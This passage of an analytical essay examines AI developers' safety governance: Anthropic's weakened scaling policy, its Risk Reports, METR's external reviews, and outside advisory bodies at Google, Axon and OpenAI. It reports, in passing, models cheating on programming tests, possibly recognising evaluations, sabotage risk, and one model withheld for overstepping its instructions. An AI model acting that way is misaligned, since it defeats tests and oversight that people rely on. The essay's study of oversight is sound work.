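| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Removed |
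| ASL-3 protections | Required | Kept |
| Responsible Scaling Officer, staff reporting channel, yearly outside check of procedure | Required | Kept |
| Plans for future safeguards | Safety levels, mostly undefined above ASL-3 | Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| Public account of risk | Reports tied to particular models | Risk Report every three to six months |

The industry-wide recommendations describe what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic promises to follow them only if its rivals do too or, as GovAI notes, if Anthropic has a clear lead.

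The Frontier Safety Roadmap is Anthropic's public list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic calls the goals non-binding, but it grades itself on them and says it will try not to lower one merely because it can't reach it. One goal, set in February with a deadline of 1 January 2027, required Anthropic's own testers to become at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company had only moderate confidence of success and finished in October, almost three months early. A target can evidently get work done without a penalty, but Anthropic chose this one and judged the result, so outsiders can't tell how much the Roadmap added to what the testers would have done anyway.

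A Risk Report gives Anthropic's view of the total risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It must also list times when safeguards differed from what the previous report described. Karnofsky thinks staff will find it easier to be honest in these reports because no finding automatically forces the company to stop.

Anthropic has amended the policy four more times. Most of the changes were small, and some tightened the policy while others loosened it. Anthropic must now disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report, but it has to show the full text to at least 200 employees rather than to all staff with ordinary clearance. In May, version 3.3 refined the rule at issue in the dispute over Claude Mythos Preview. The rule now requires a fresh analysis only if a new model is significantly more capable than every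 model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, and a system card counts as such an analysis.

### The argument for a weaker promise

Anthropic and Karnofsky give overlapping reasons for the rewrite, which amount to this argument:

1. The danger to the public depends on what all frontier developers do.
2. If one careful developer stops, less careful ones take the lead and set the pace.
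3. If crossing a threshold would force a company to stop, its staff come under pressure to find that no model has crossed it.
4. A modest promise that the company will keep is therefore better than an ambitious one that it won't.

The danger does depend on everyone, but that doesn't make one company's conduct unimportant, least of all if its own model escapes its control.

GovAI accepts that a company that stops alone may simply fall behind. Karnofsky thinks that protecting model weights from the best-resourced governments would mean pausing for years, or slowing down enough to have a similar effect. In support, Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which calls its highest standard of protection "currently not possible". This is a strong argument against an open-ended promise to stop, but a much weaker one against a limited promise, such as holding a model for up to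 three months while the company brings its safeguards up to the required level. Anthropic's delays of November 2026 suggest that it can accept losing some weeks.

Karnofsky answers that nobody can specify the right conditions for a pause in advance, because they would depend on the politics of the moment and on who would find the evidence convincing. He has a private document on when a unilateral pause would be right, and says he may publish a version of it. That would give outsiders a standard to hold Anthropic to, even if the company labelled it non-binding, as it did the Roadmap.

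Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would alarm anyone. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer argue that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this situation a "grey zone" and expects companies to spend a long time in it. He thinks a company that paused in it would look alarmist, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. GovAI holds instead that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and could have spurred collective action. Neither prediction has had a fair test. But Karnofsky was relying on the politics of early 2026, which soon changed. By November, Amodei was proposing legal speed limits on AI that improves itself, and the White House had endorsed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies.

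Anthropic and Karnofsky also describe the underlying problem differently. The policy calls it a collective action problem, in which every company might be willing to slow down if the others did. Karnofsky disagrees because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, Anthropic's new promises to match careful competitors will rarely come into effect. He describes the promises as a way to signal intentions.

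Karnofsky reports first-hand an "enormous amount of pressure" on staff to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. One way to relieve that pressure is to remove the consequence of crossing a capability threshold. Another is to let somebody outside the company decide whether a model has crossed it. thezvi relays a critic's point that if a company can't trust itself to measure accurately when a pause is at stake, that is evidence against self-governance.

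GovAI reaches the same conclusion as Anthropic by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind. It could have kept it and then used its exception for competitors, which would have tempted it to play down how much risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. GovAI prefers the third option, although its first reaction to the rewrite was rather negative. It also thinks Anthropic could have offered more in exchange without much difficulty, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for releases above some level of capability.

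### What people thought Anthropic had promised

GovAI's comparison covers only what Anthropic should have done in 2026, but critics object to what the company had led people to believe before then. In the comments under Karnofsky's post, one critic recalls more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees said that the policy bound the company to the mast. The critic had replied that no company moving at Anthropic's speed could protect its weights from state-backed hackers, so Anthropic would change the requirement before having to meet it. Employees dismissed this prediction, but it turned out to be right.

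The critic singles out an old exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, insisted that the policy clearly stated when the company would pause. Hubinger answers that he was describing what the policy required, not predicting that it would never change. He adds that he had always expected such policies to work by becoming regulation, which he now thinks is extremely unlikely. The critic compares this to a website that assures a user it will never share private messages, then changes its privacy policy a week later and shares them.

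Hubinger's distinction is accurate, but most people who heard the word "commitment" would not have thought of it. Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic is responsible for this. He also says the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is a generous description of the first version. According to GovAI, that version's only exception was for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being close to causing a global catastrophe, and Anthropic broadened the exception a year later.

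People acted on the promise, and the critic describes meeting some who assumed that advanced models would be safe from Chinese theft because Anthropic had committed to making them so. thezvi credits the company with admitting in advance that it would not keep its word, but argues that it broke promises others had relied on and made future cooperation between laboratories and governments harder. A company that uses a promise to recruit staff and win over sceptics gets some benefit immediately. If it withdraws the promise before doing what it requires, the promise has done more to legitimise the company's work than to constrain it.

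### The threshold Anthropic reached nine months later

In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years, including one for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's position on that threshold changed in the filings for its stock market listing. On 2 November, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it told investors it had determined that it had met the current version, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

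Under the old policy, as Karnofsky describes it, such a finding would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down on its own unless it could protect its models against states. Nobody can be sure what would have happened, because the company could have invoked its exception for competitors and the two policies define the threshold somewhat differently. The current policy calls for security research, central records of all important AI development, checks on the models' behaviour and more testing of safeguards. It requires a delay only in certain cases that depend on competitors, for example if Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model. The rewrite probably removed a real constraint less than a year before it would have mattered.

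The same events give some support to the claim about honesty. Anthropic declared that it had crossed a threshold when doing so would not halt its work. But it made the declaration in a prospectus, where misleading investors carries legal risk, and Zinner found no separate announcement on its website. The August Risk Report is a better test, because staff wrote it when the finding would no longer have forced a pause. They estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, thought the public version understated the acceleration and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. The report's conclusion was therefore defensible, but the public account was not fully candid even without the threat of a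 pause.

Anthropic had also reworded this threshold twice since February. The second rewording took effect on 8 July, a week before the date at which METR considered it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic specified that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace steady. This looks like a correction, because the threshold is meant to identify self-reinforcing progress. It also made the threshold harder to reach just as the company was approaching it. Anthropic still declared the threshold met four months later, which makes it less likely that the rewording was meant to avoid doing so.

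It is unclear how much outside scrutiny the finding brings. The policy requires an external review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic based its finding on future models and does not think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest release at the time, has crossed the threshold. On a narrow reading, the requirement does not yet apply, because the company has met the threshold but no existing model has. Anthropic may also change the policy again. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company is considering an update meant to keep humans in control of how it develops new models.

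### The statement of November 2026

On 18 November, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a statement in which public figures condemned the company's pursuit of AI that can build itself. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the signatories included institute chair Max Tegmark, psychologist Steven Pinker, and co-founders of xAI and Hugging Face.

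The statement calls for limits on Anthropic's political influence. Tegmark accuses the company's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while pressing ahead in private and telling potential investors that self-improving AI is their competitive advantage.

Techkoll includes no reply from Anthropic, but Amodei defended the company's strategy in his essay that month. He argues that a leading company can move others towards safer practices because recruits and customers reward it for adopting them. He calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, since it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He writes that if Anthropic stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop".

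The list of signatories shows how much trust Anthropic has lost, though at least one signatory co-founded a competitor. It doesn't show that the company has become more reckless. Amodei's assurance is broader than the old promise to pause, but it depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe, so nobody outside the company could show that they had broken it.

### Amendments at other companies

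GovAI worried that other developers would use Anthropic's version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return. There is no clear case of this so far. OpenAI replaced its firm limit on deployment with a more flexible assessment in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. It announced another revision in August 2026 while dealing with the Hugging Face incident, which explains the timing better than anything Anthropic had done.

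Amending the text is at least as easy at OpenAI, where leadership decides, as at Anthropic. But OpenAI's most damaging mistake was amending too late, because it still had no Critical standard when one was needed for GPT-6 Astra. A rule that isn't updated as models change can constrain a company as little as one it keeps loosening.

### Rules for changing the rules

A notice period would be the simplest safeguard against last-minute changes. The dates of Anthropic's amendments show what it would and would not catch.

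| Change | In force | Event it affected | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to define ASL-4 first dropped | 31 March 2025 | Release of Claude Opus 4 | 52 |
| More insiders excluded | 14 May 2025 | Release of Claude Opus 4 | 8 |
| Implied promise to pause dropped | 24 February 2026 | AI research threshold met | 259 |
| AI research threshold reworded | 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold met | 125 |

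If Anthropic had needed to give 60 days' notice from those dates, both of the older rules would still have applied to Opus 4. The company would have had to meet them, delay the model or admit a breach. It could also have proposed the changes earlier, which would have given critics time to object. The notice period would have made no difference to version 3.0, because Anthropic weakened that rule well before it needed to.

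Blocking version 3.0 would have required the power to veto it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a Risk Report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by the risks that other developers already create, but the board only has to consult the Trust about changes to the policy itself. Anthropic could require the Trust's consent for any change that weakens a safeguard and let the board make rules stricter without it. The value of that consent would depend on how independent the trustees are.

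Anthropic already does fairly well at publishing reasons. It keeps a changelog and marked-up copies of most versions, and its August Risk Report has a section on policy changes since the previous report. But GovAI found no explanation for the removal of radiological and nuclear risks, and Obsolete noted that the abandoned promise about ASL-4 appeared in a marked-up copy but not in the main version history.

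A developer could also promise that the rules in force when it starts training a model will apply to that model until its release. It could still correct a bad rule for the next model, but it could not lower the standard for one that was nearly finished. If a rule turned out to be dangerous or absurd, an outside reviewer could approve an exception.

Karnofsky wants less friction than he encountered with version 3.0, and he wants people to judge each change on its merits without assuming that a looser rule is worse. Advance notice and published reasons would help them do that while the company could still change its mind. But a company could repeal its notice requirement as easily as any other rule. To bind the company, the requirement would have to apply to its own repeal, and someone outside the company would need the power to enforce it.

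## Outsiders who can only advise or report

Most outsiders who work with AI developers cannot enforce anything. They can constrain a company only by changing what its leaders believe or by making a decision more damaging for them, and they have roughly four ways to do this.

Advisers can try to persuade executives, and this works best before the executives announce a plan, because a later change of mind looks like a retreat. Advisers can also have an indirect influence when employees who already had doubts quote them in an internal argument. Both kinds of persuasion leave little public evidence.

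An adviser can make an objection public. In the earlier inequality, this raises both the chance that outsiders learn of a decision and the damage to the company's reputation if they do. Advisers who have promised confidentiality can't easily do this, so their objections may reach the public only through leaks.

Resigning also attracts publicity, and people tend to believe an adviser who gives something up. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that complaints carry more weight when the complainer can leave. He also warned that the people most inclined to complain are often the first to go.

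An adviser can also put a disagreement on record. A written warning makes it riskier for executives to go ahead, as with OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, but they may respond by no longer asking for written advice.

### Google's council and Axon's board

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Its eight members were to meet four times that year and discuss subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. One of them was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her because of her positions on transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. On 4 April, before the council had met, Google dissolved it and said it would find other ways of getting outside opinions. It did not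 set up a similar council afterwards, and continued to rely on its own staff and executives to judge products against its AI principles.

Publicity changed Google's decision about who should advise it, not a decision about an AI product. The pressure came mainly from employees, whom Google needed far more than it needed the council. The council's members never had a chance to advise on anything.

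Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, is a better test because its AI ethics board worked for four years. In 2019, the board published a report advising against facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it. Axon had no such product on the market, so it gave up no existing sales by agreeing. The technology was also unreliable, and San Francisco had just banned its own agencies from using it. Still, the board gave specific advice before Axon had committed itself, and Axon publicly accepted that advice.

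The board had less success with drones. In spring 2022, it voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of a drone armed with a Taser. A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, chief executive Rick Smith announced that Axon would develop Taser drones to stop school shooters, a much broader plan than the trial the board had rejected. The board objected publicly. Three days later, Axon paused the project, just as nine members were resigning. Smith said he had wanted to start a public discussion and the members had left before the company could address their questions.

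The board's vote did not prevent the announcement. The public objections and resignations probably contributed to the pause, though many other people were also criticising the plan. Axon also had fairly little to lose by pausing, since it had only a concept and no finished product.

The members who resigned gave up whatever influence they had over Axon's later decisions. Axon later created a new advisory body, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list. The old board's 2019 advice had therefore held for about six years. Axon called the trial early field research, not a product launch. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had served on the old board, objected that the company was going ahead without enough public debate or expert scrutiny. The old board no longer existed by then,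 so nobody can know whether it would have stopped the trial.

### OpenAI's Expert Council and erotic chat

OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. Hours later, Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, he had not warned his employees.

The council's founding announcement, OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), gave it the job of advising and asking questions, and stated that OpenAI would "remain responsible for the decisions we make". The announcement included no promise to publish the council's advice or respond to it. It did report that OpenAI had consulted some of the members individually about parental controls, and that they had helped it choose which controls to build first and how to word messages to parents whose teenager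 might be in distress. These members persuaded OpenAI, but on the details of a feature it was already building.

Erotic chat raised the harder question of whether to build a feature at all. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that council members had expressed strong reservations but OpenAI told them it was going ahead anyway. The article says they were unanimous and furious when they met the company's representatives in January 2026. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would get access to erotic chat. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

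OpenAI had its own arguments for allowing erotica. It wanted to treat adults as adults, and some employees thought a ban rested on the same logic as old bans on LGBT content. The company planned to allow only text and to keep blocking scenes involving children or a lack of consent. It also said that it trained its models not to encourage exclusive relationships and that it would monitor the long-term effects. OpenAI had chosen the council's psychologists and child-development researchers to think about well-being, so it could reasonably have decided that adults' freedom outweighed their advice. But Altman had suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue, which gave the company a commercial reason to discount that advice.

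In early March, OpenAI postponed the feature, saying it wanted to focus on work that was "a higher priority for more users", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* (2026). The *Journal*'s sources also cited internal concerns and technical problems. At one point, the system for estimating users' ages had misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. About 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week, so at that rate the system would have misclassified about 12 million of them, although not all would have looked for erotic chats. OpenAI replied that its system performed about as well as others in the industry and that none could be foolproof.

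Later that month, OpenAI confirmed to the *Financial Times* that it had shelved the feature indefinitely. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026) attributes the decision to employees' and investors' concerns, and reports that OpenAI had trouble training models that had previously avoided erotic content. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* describes investors' criticism and internal resistance as decisive. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) adds the advisers to these groups. It also reports that OpenAI had closed its video app, Sora, that same week, which fits the explanation that the company was cutting side projects. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still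 restricted erotica.

The council got the outcome it wanted, but its objections probably weren't the main cause. OpenAI carried on with the plan for about two months after hearing them, and the faulty age checks and the shift in priorities are enough to explain the postponement. Staff had also objected when a group of employees and executives proposed erotic products in 2024, and those ideas faded a year before the council existed.

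The council may have had more effect on the decision to shelve the feature. The *Journal* had made the council's objections public earlier in March, so anxious employees and investors could point to a unanimous warning from experts OpenAI had chosen. According to Android Authority, OpenAI wanted to research the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on the product. Emotional dependence was one of the council's two main concerns, though OpenAI's own staff had also raised it.

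If the council helped, it probably did so through a leak. The Decoder writes that its members "voted" against the feature, but the *Journal* describes only a unanimous reaction in a meeting. If the members had published a written recommendation in January, employees and investors would have seen it two months earlier, and OpenAI would have had to explain why it disagreed.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

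External reviewers leave a better record than advisory panels because they write down what they examined and where they disagree. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. It has also tested OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents inside the company, and in October 2026 it publicly reported gaps in that system.

The first of the Anthropic reviews was a trial run. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft and let it interview staff. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic revised its report, the published review listed three significant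 issues and nine minor ones, some of them new. METR agreed with the report's main conclusion.

The next review covered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic published its sabotage report on 10 February 2026, and METR officially began its review the next day, when customers already had the model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but raises two main objections. Opus 4.6 might have recognised that it was being tested, which would make its good behaviour in the tests less reassuring, and Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of what the model could do on its own.

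METR also cited its own finding that Opus 4.6 had cheated in more than 10% of runs on one set of long programming tasks. This was probably more than twice its predecessor's rate, although the comparison was rough. METR treated this as a sign that Anthropic's tests might have missed other misbehaviour.

Anthropic revised the report after seeing a draft of METR's review, and METR then removed two significant issues and six minor ones. One of these was that Anthropic should have stated more clearly, preferably as claims a test could refute, which abilities a model would need for sabotage. METR's two main objections remained. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and recommended reading the review of the original. This keeps the corrected mistakes on record, so a company can't erase a criticism by fixing the text before the review comes out.

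### A survey of 16 employees

METR was more critical of another Anthropic document, the Risk Report of February 2026. In one section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It reasoned that the model could not easily replace even an entry-level researcher at the company, so it was not close to automating research as a whole. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

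METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several problems with that survey. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen "Unlikely", and the result would have looked unanimously reassuring despite a nearly even chance.

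At first, three employees thought such a replacement was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify their answers, but not the employees who had given reassuring ones. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but thought people might feel less free to give an alarming answer in conversation than in a survey. Anthropic had also told employees in the survey's introduction that their answers would help rule the threshold in or out, and the table containing the key question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

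Even neutral questions might not have helped much, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower.

METR also questioned the argument itself, because ruling out full automation didn't rule out the danger. AI could speed up research dramatically before it replaced every researcher, for instance if it ran all the experiments while people chose the overall direction.

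METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR still agreed with the claim, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It writes that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

METR expected Anthropic to correct two things in the text. One of the five employees had never directly answered the key question, even after the follow-up, so the claim about what every participant believed was wrong. Anthropic had also left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements to the model's tools, which made the survey sound slightly more reassuring than it was. METR dropped both points from an updated version of its review but kept its criticisms of the survey and the argument.

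There is no public sign that the review changed a decision about Opus 4.6. Anthropic kept selling the model and did not reverse its finding that the model was below the threshold. That was reasonable, since METR agreed about the risk and did not ask for anything else. But METR could agree partly because the review came after months of uneventful public use, evidence that did not exist before the release. METR writes that without outside evidence it would have asked for much more information and might have called some of the problems critical. A review with the same standards before the release might therefore have delayed the model, or at least forced Anthropic to produce better evidence.

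The review may have affected Anthropic's later work. METR had asked Anthropic to replace a small survey with tests that could show the limits of its models. By August, Anthropic was reporting scores on a test of how well its models could substitute for its researchers. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) gives scores of 62.8% for Anthropic's most capable internal model and 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. This test is closer to what METR wanted, but Anthropic may have planned it anyway.

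METR's recommendations on monitoring would be a clearer test of its influence. In March, METR advised Anthropic to extend monitoring of its programming agent, Claude Code, from about 10% to nearly 100%. If a later Risk Report recorded that change and credited the review, outsiders would have evidence that METR had changed the company's conduct as well as the wording of its reports.

### When Anthropic must seek a review

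Anthropic obtained METR's 2026 reviews voluntarily. Version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy requires a full external review only when a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the report's public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions.

The redaction condition gives Anthropic a good incentive, since it can avoid a compulsory review by telling the public more. The condition is also fairly hard to evade, because the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report is too heavily redacted, and at least 200 employees see the full text and can object.

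The condition about capability is weaker because it requires a review only after Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, and an outsider would be most useful in checking whether it has. Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, so the policy would not have required an outside review of the survey behind that conclusion. The Trust can request a review even when the policy doesn't require one. Thezvi notes that the Trust had not requested one for the August report and thinks it should at least request one for the next report.

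Anthropic's policy requires it to choose reviewers who understand how AI tests can mislead and who have reasons to be candid. They can't belong to a team whose income and reputation depend entirely on working with Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, its reviewers and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. The policy defines these as family ties, romantic relationships and shared homes, so friends and former colleagues can still be reviewers. The field is small and many people in it know each other, so a stricter rule would exclude much of it.

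The timetable makes it hard for a reviewer to influence the decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the Risk Report, including any plans for development or release that depend on it, and then send it to the board and the Trust. Anthropic has up to a week after that to give it to the reviewer, whom it asks to comment publicly within 30 days. The comments could therefore arrive 37 days after the report reached the board. The executives may see informal feedback from other outsiders before they decide, but they need not wait for the formal review. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this, but the review would still come after the executives' approval.

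The rules on publication are much better. In the 2026 reviews, METR was bound by a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't. Its only edit was to have METR reword the description of one minor issue, which revealed too much about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6. METR could also say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared. Under the policy, a reviewer must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish anything, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

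GovAI values Risk Reports for their transparency but points out that they still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. External reviewers help because they can see information the public can't. Thezvi, working from the public text in August, found many of the claims hard to evaluate from outside. METR had been able to ask more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. Such access can also help the company, since some of the answers led METR to withdraw or soften its criticisms.

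### Who appoints, who pays and who may publish

| Outsiders | Appointed by | Funded by | What they may publish | When their advice comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council | Google | Google | Google planned a summary of discussions | Never met |
| Axon's board | Axon | Axon | Its own reports and statements | Before the drone announcement |
| OpenAI's Expert Council | OpenAI | OpenAI | No public rule | Before the planned launch |
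| METR, 2026 reviews | Anthropic, by agreement | METR | Full reviews, subject to a veto | After release |
| Reviewers required by Anthropic's policy | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | Not specified | Anything that is not confidential | After executives approve the report |

Axon and OpenAI each chose their own advisers, received candid advice from them, and rejected it. Axon's board voted against its drone, and OpenAI's council unanimously opposed erotic chat. Neither company's problem was that it had picked advisers who told it what it wanted to hear, which critics often suspect companies will do. Independent appointment might still matter for who stays on a panel after a dispute, because a company can replace advisers who opposed it or let the panel lapse.

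Money matters less than access in METR's case. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free use of models and computing power. But it can't review confidential evidence unless a company shares it, and a company that disliked one review could decline the next. METR therefore has some reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Its blunt criticism of the survey suggests this has not made it timid, at least when it agreed with the company about the overall risk. Nobody has yet seen what would happen if METR concluded that a model on sale was too dangerous.

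The right to publish seems to help most when a company knows in advance that its critics will use it. Anthropic improved its reports while METR was still drafting its reviews, probably in part because any issue it didn't fix would become public. OpenAI had no such reason to answer its council in January. But the right to publish doesn't always work. Axon knew its board could speak publicly, and Smith announced the drone anyway.

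Timing limits what outside reviewers can achieve. Before a release, a company can still change the product, but it may be reluctant to show outsiders its plans. After a release, reviewers have more evidence but less influence. Anthropic could get some of both benefits by having a reviewer check its main safety argument before release and again a few months later. This would take time, and reviewers would need enough staff to keep up with several releases a year.

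Advisory panels need something simpler, a public record of their advice. OpenAI could let its council submit a written recommendation before a launch, then publish it with the company's reply on launch day, as rules for some government advisory committees already encourage. The company would keep the final say and could remove trade secrets. Some advisers might be less frank if they knew their advice would be published, and OpenAI might consult them less often. But the council's January objections became public anyway, through unnamed sources and without a written reply from OpenAI.

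## Boards and trusts with power over the company

A few bodies can do more than advise. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect directors. But the power to stop a release is of little use if members learn about a problem after the launch or have nobody to help them check what the company tells them. Members must also be willing to use it while employees, investors and customers wait for the product. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and most of them lost their seats within a week.

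### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the whole company. Investors had put billions of dollars into the for-profit arm, but even Microsoft had no seat on the board, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*. Four of the six directors could dismiss CEO Sam Altman without anyone else's permission, and they did so on 17 November, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

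Microsoft soon offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. The signers included the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal days earlier. By 22 November, OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and only one of the four directors, Adam D'Angelo, kept a seat. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public* attributes the outcome to a revolt by employees and investors.

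The board could choose a new chief executive, but it couldn't make employees stay. They could leave together for Microsoft, which already had rights to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computing power. Many also stood to make money from a planned sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale at risk. Investors had no vote, but they could withhold future funding. In the earlier inequality, the prospect of losing staff gives a company more reason to keep a safety promise, but in 2023 it prevented the board from standing by its decision.

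Employees may not defeat every board that opposes an AI company's leaders. OpenAI's directors gave staff very little explanation for dismissing Sam Altman and told Microsoft only shortly before the announcement, so a better-prepared board might have held on. The dismissal also doesn't clearly show what happens when a board acts on safety grounds. A law firm that reviewed it for the new board concluded that it arose from a loss of trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so safety was at least part of the reason for the distrust. Employees are also less likely to revolt over a month's delay to one model than over the loss of a popular chief executive, so a board may find it easier to use a narrow power,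 such as delaying a model, than to dismiss the chief executive.

### How OpenAI's safety committee got its powers

The Safety and Security Committee started as an advisory group. OpenAI (2024) announced in May 2024 that the committee would make recommendations to the full board, and named Altman, the chief executive, as one of its first four members. He was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined that summer, when OpenAI still listed Altman as a member. Altman left later that year and Kolter became chair. A board resolution of 15 September 2024 set out the committee's authority to oversee safety and security in the development and deployment of models.

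The committee became more important when OpenAI decided to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider interests beyond those of its shareholders. The first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, spent more than a year reviewing it. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed the plan after they intervened. In October 2025 the attorneys general agreed not to object to the revised plan, in return for about 20 commitments.

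The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these terms on safety:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and not to the company.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of stockholders.
- The company and the Foundation must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
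- The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the applicable risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair can't be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings.

The Preparedness Framework can't anticipate every danger, and the committee's power to halt a release that the thresholds permit fills that gap. The committee might need this power for a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld for overstepping its instructions, though there is no public sign that the committee used it in that case.

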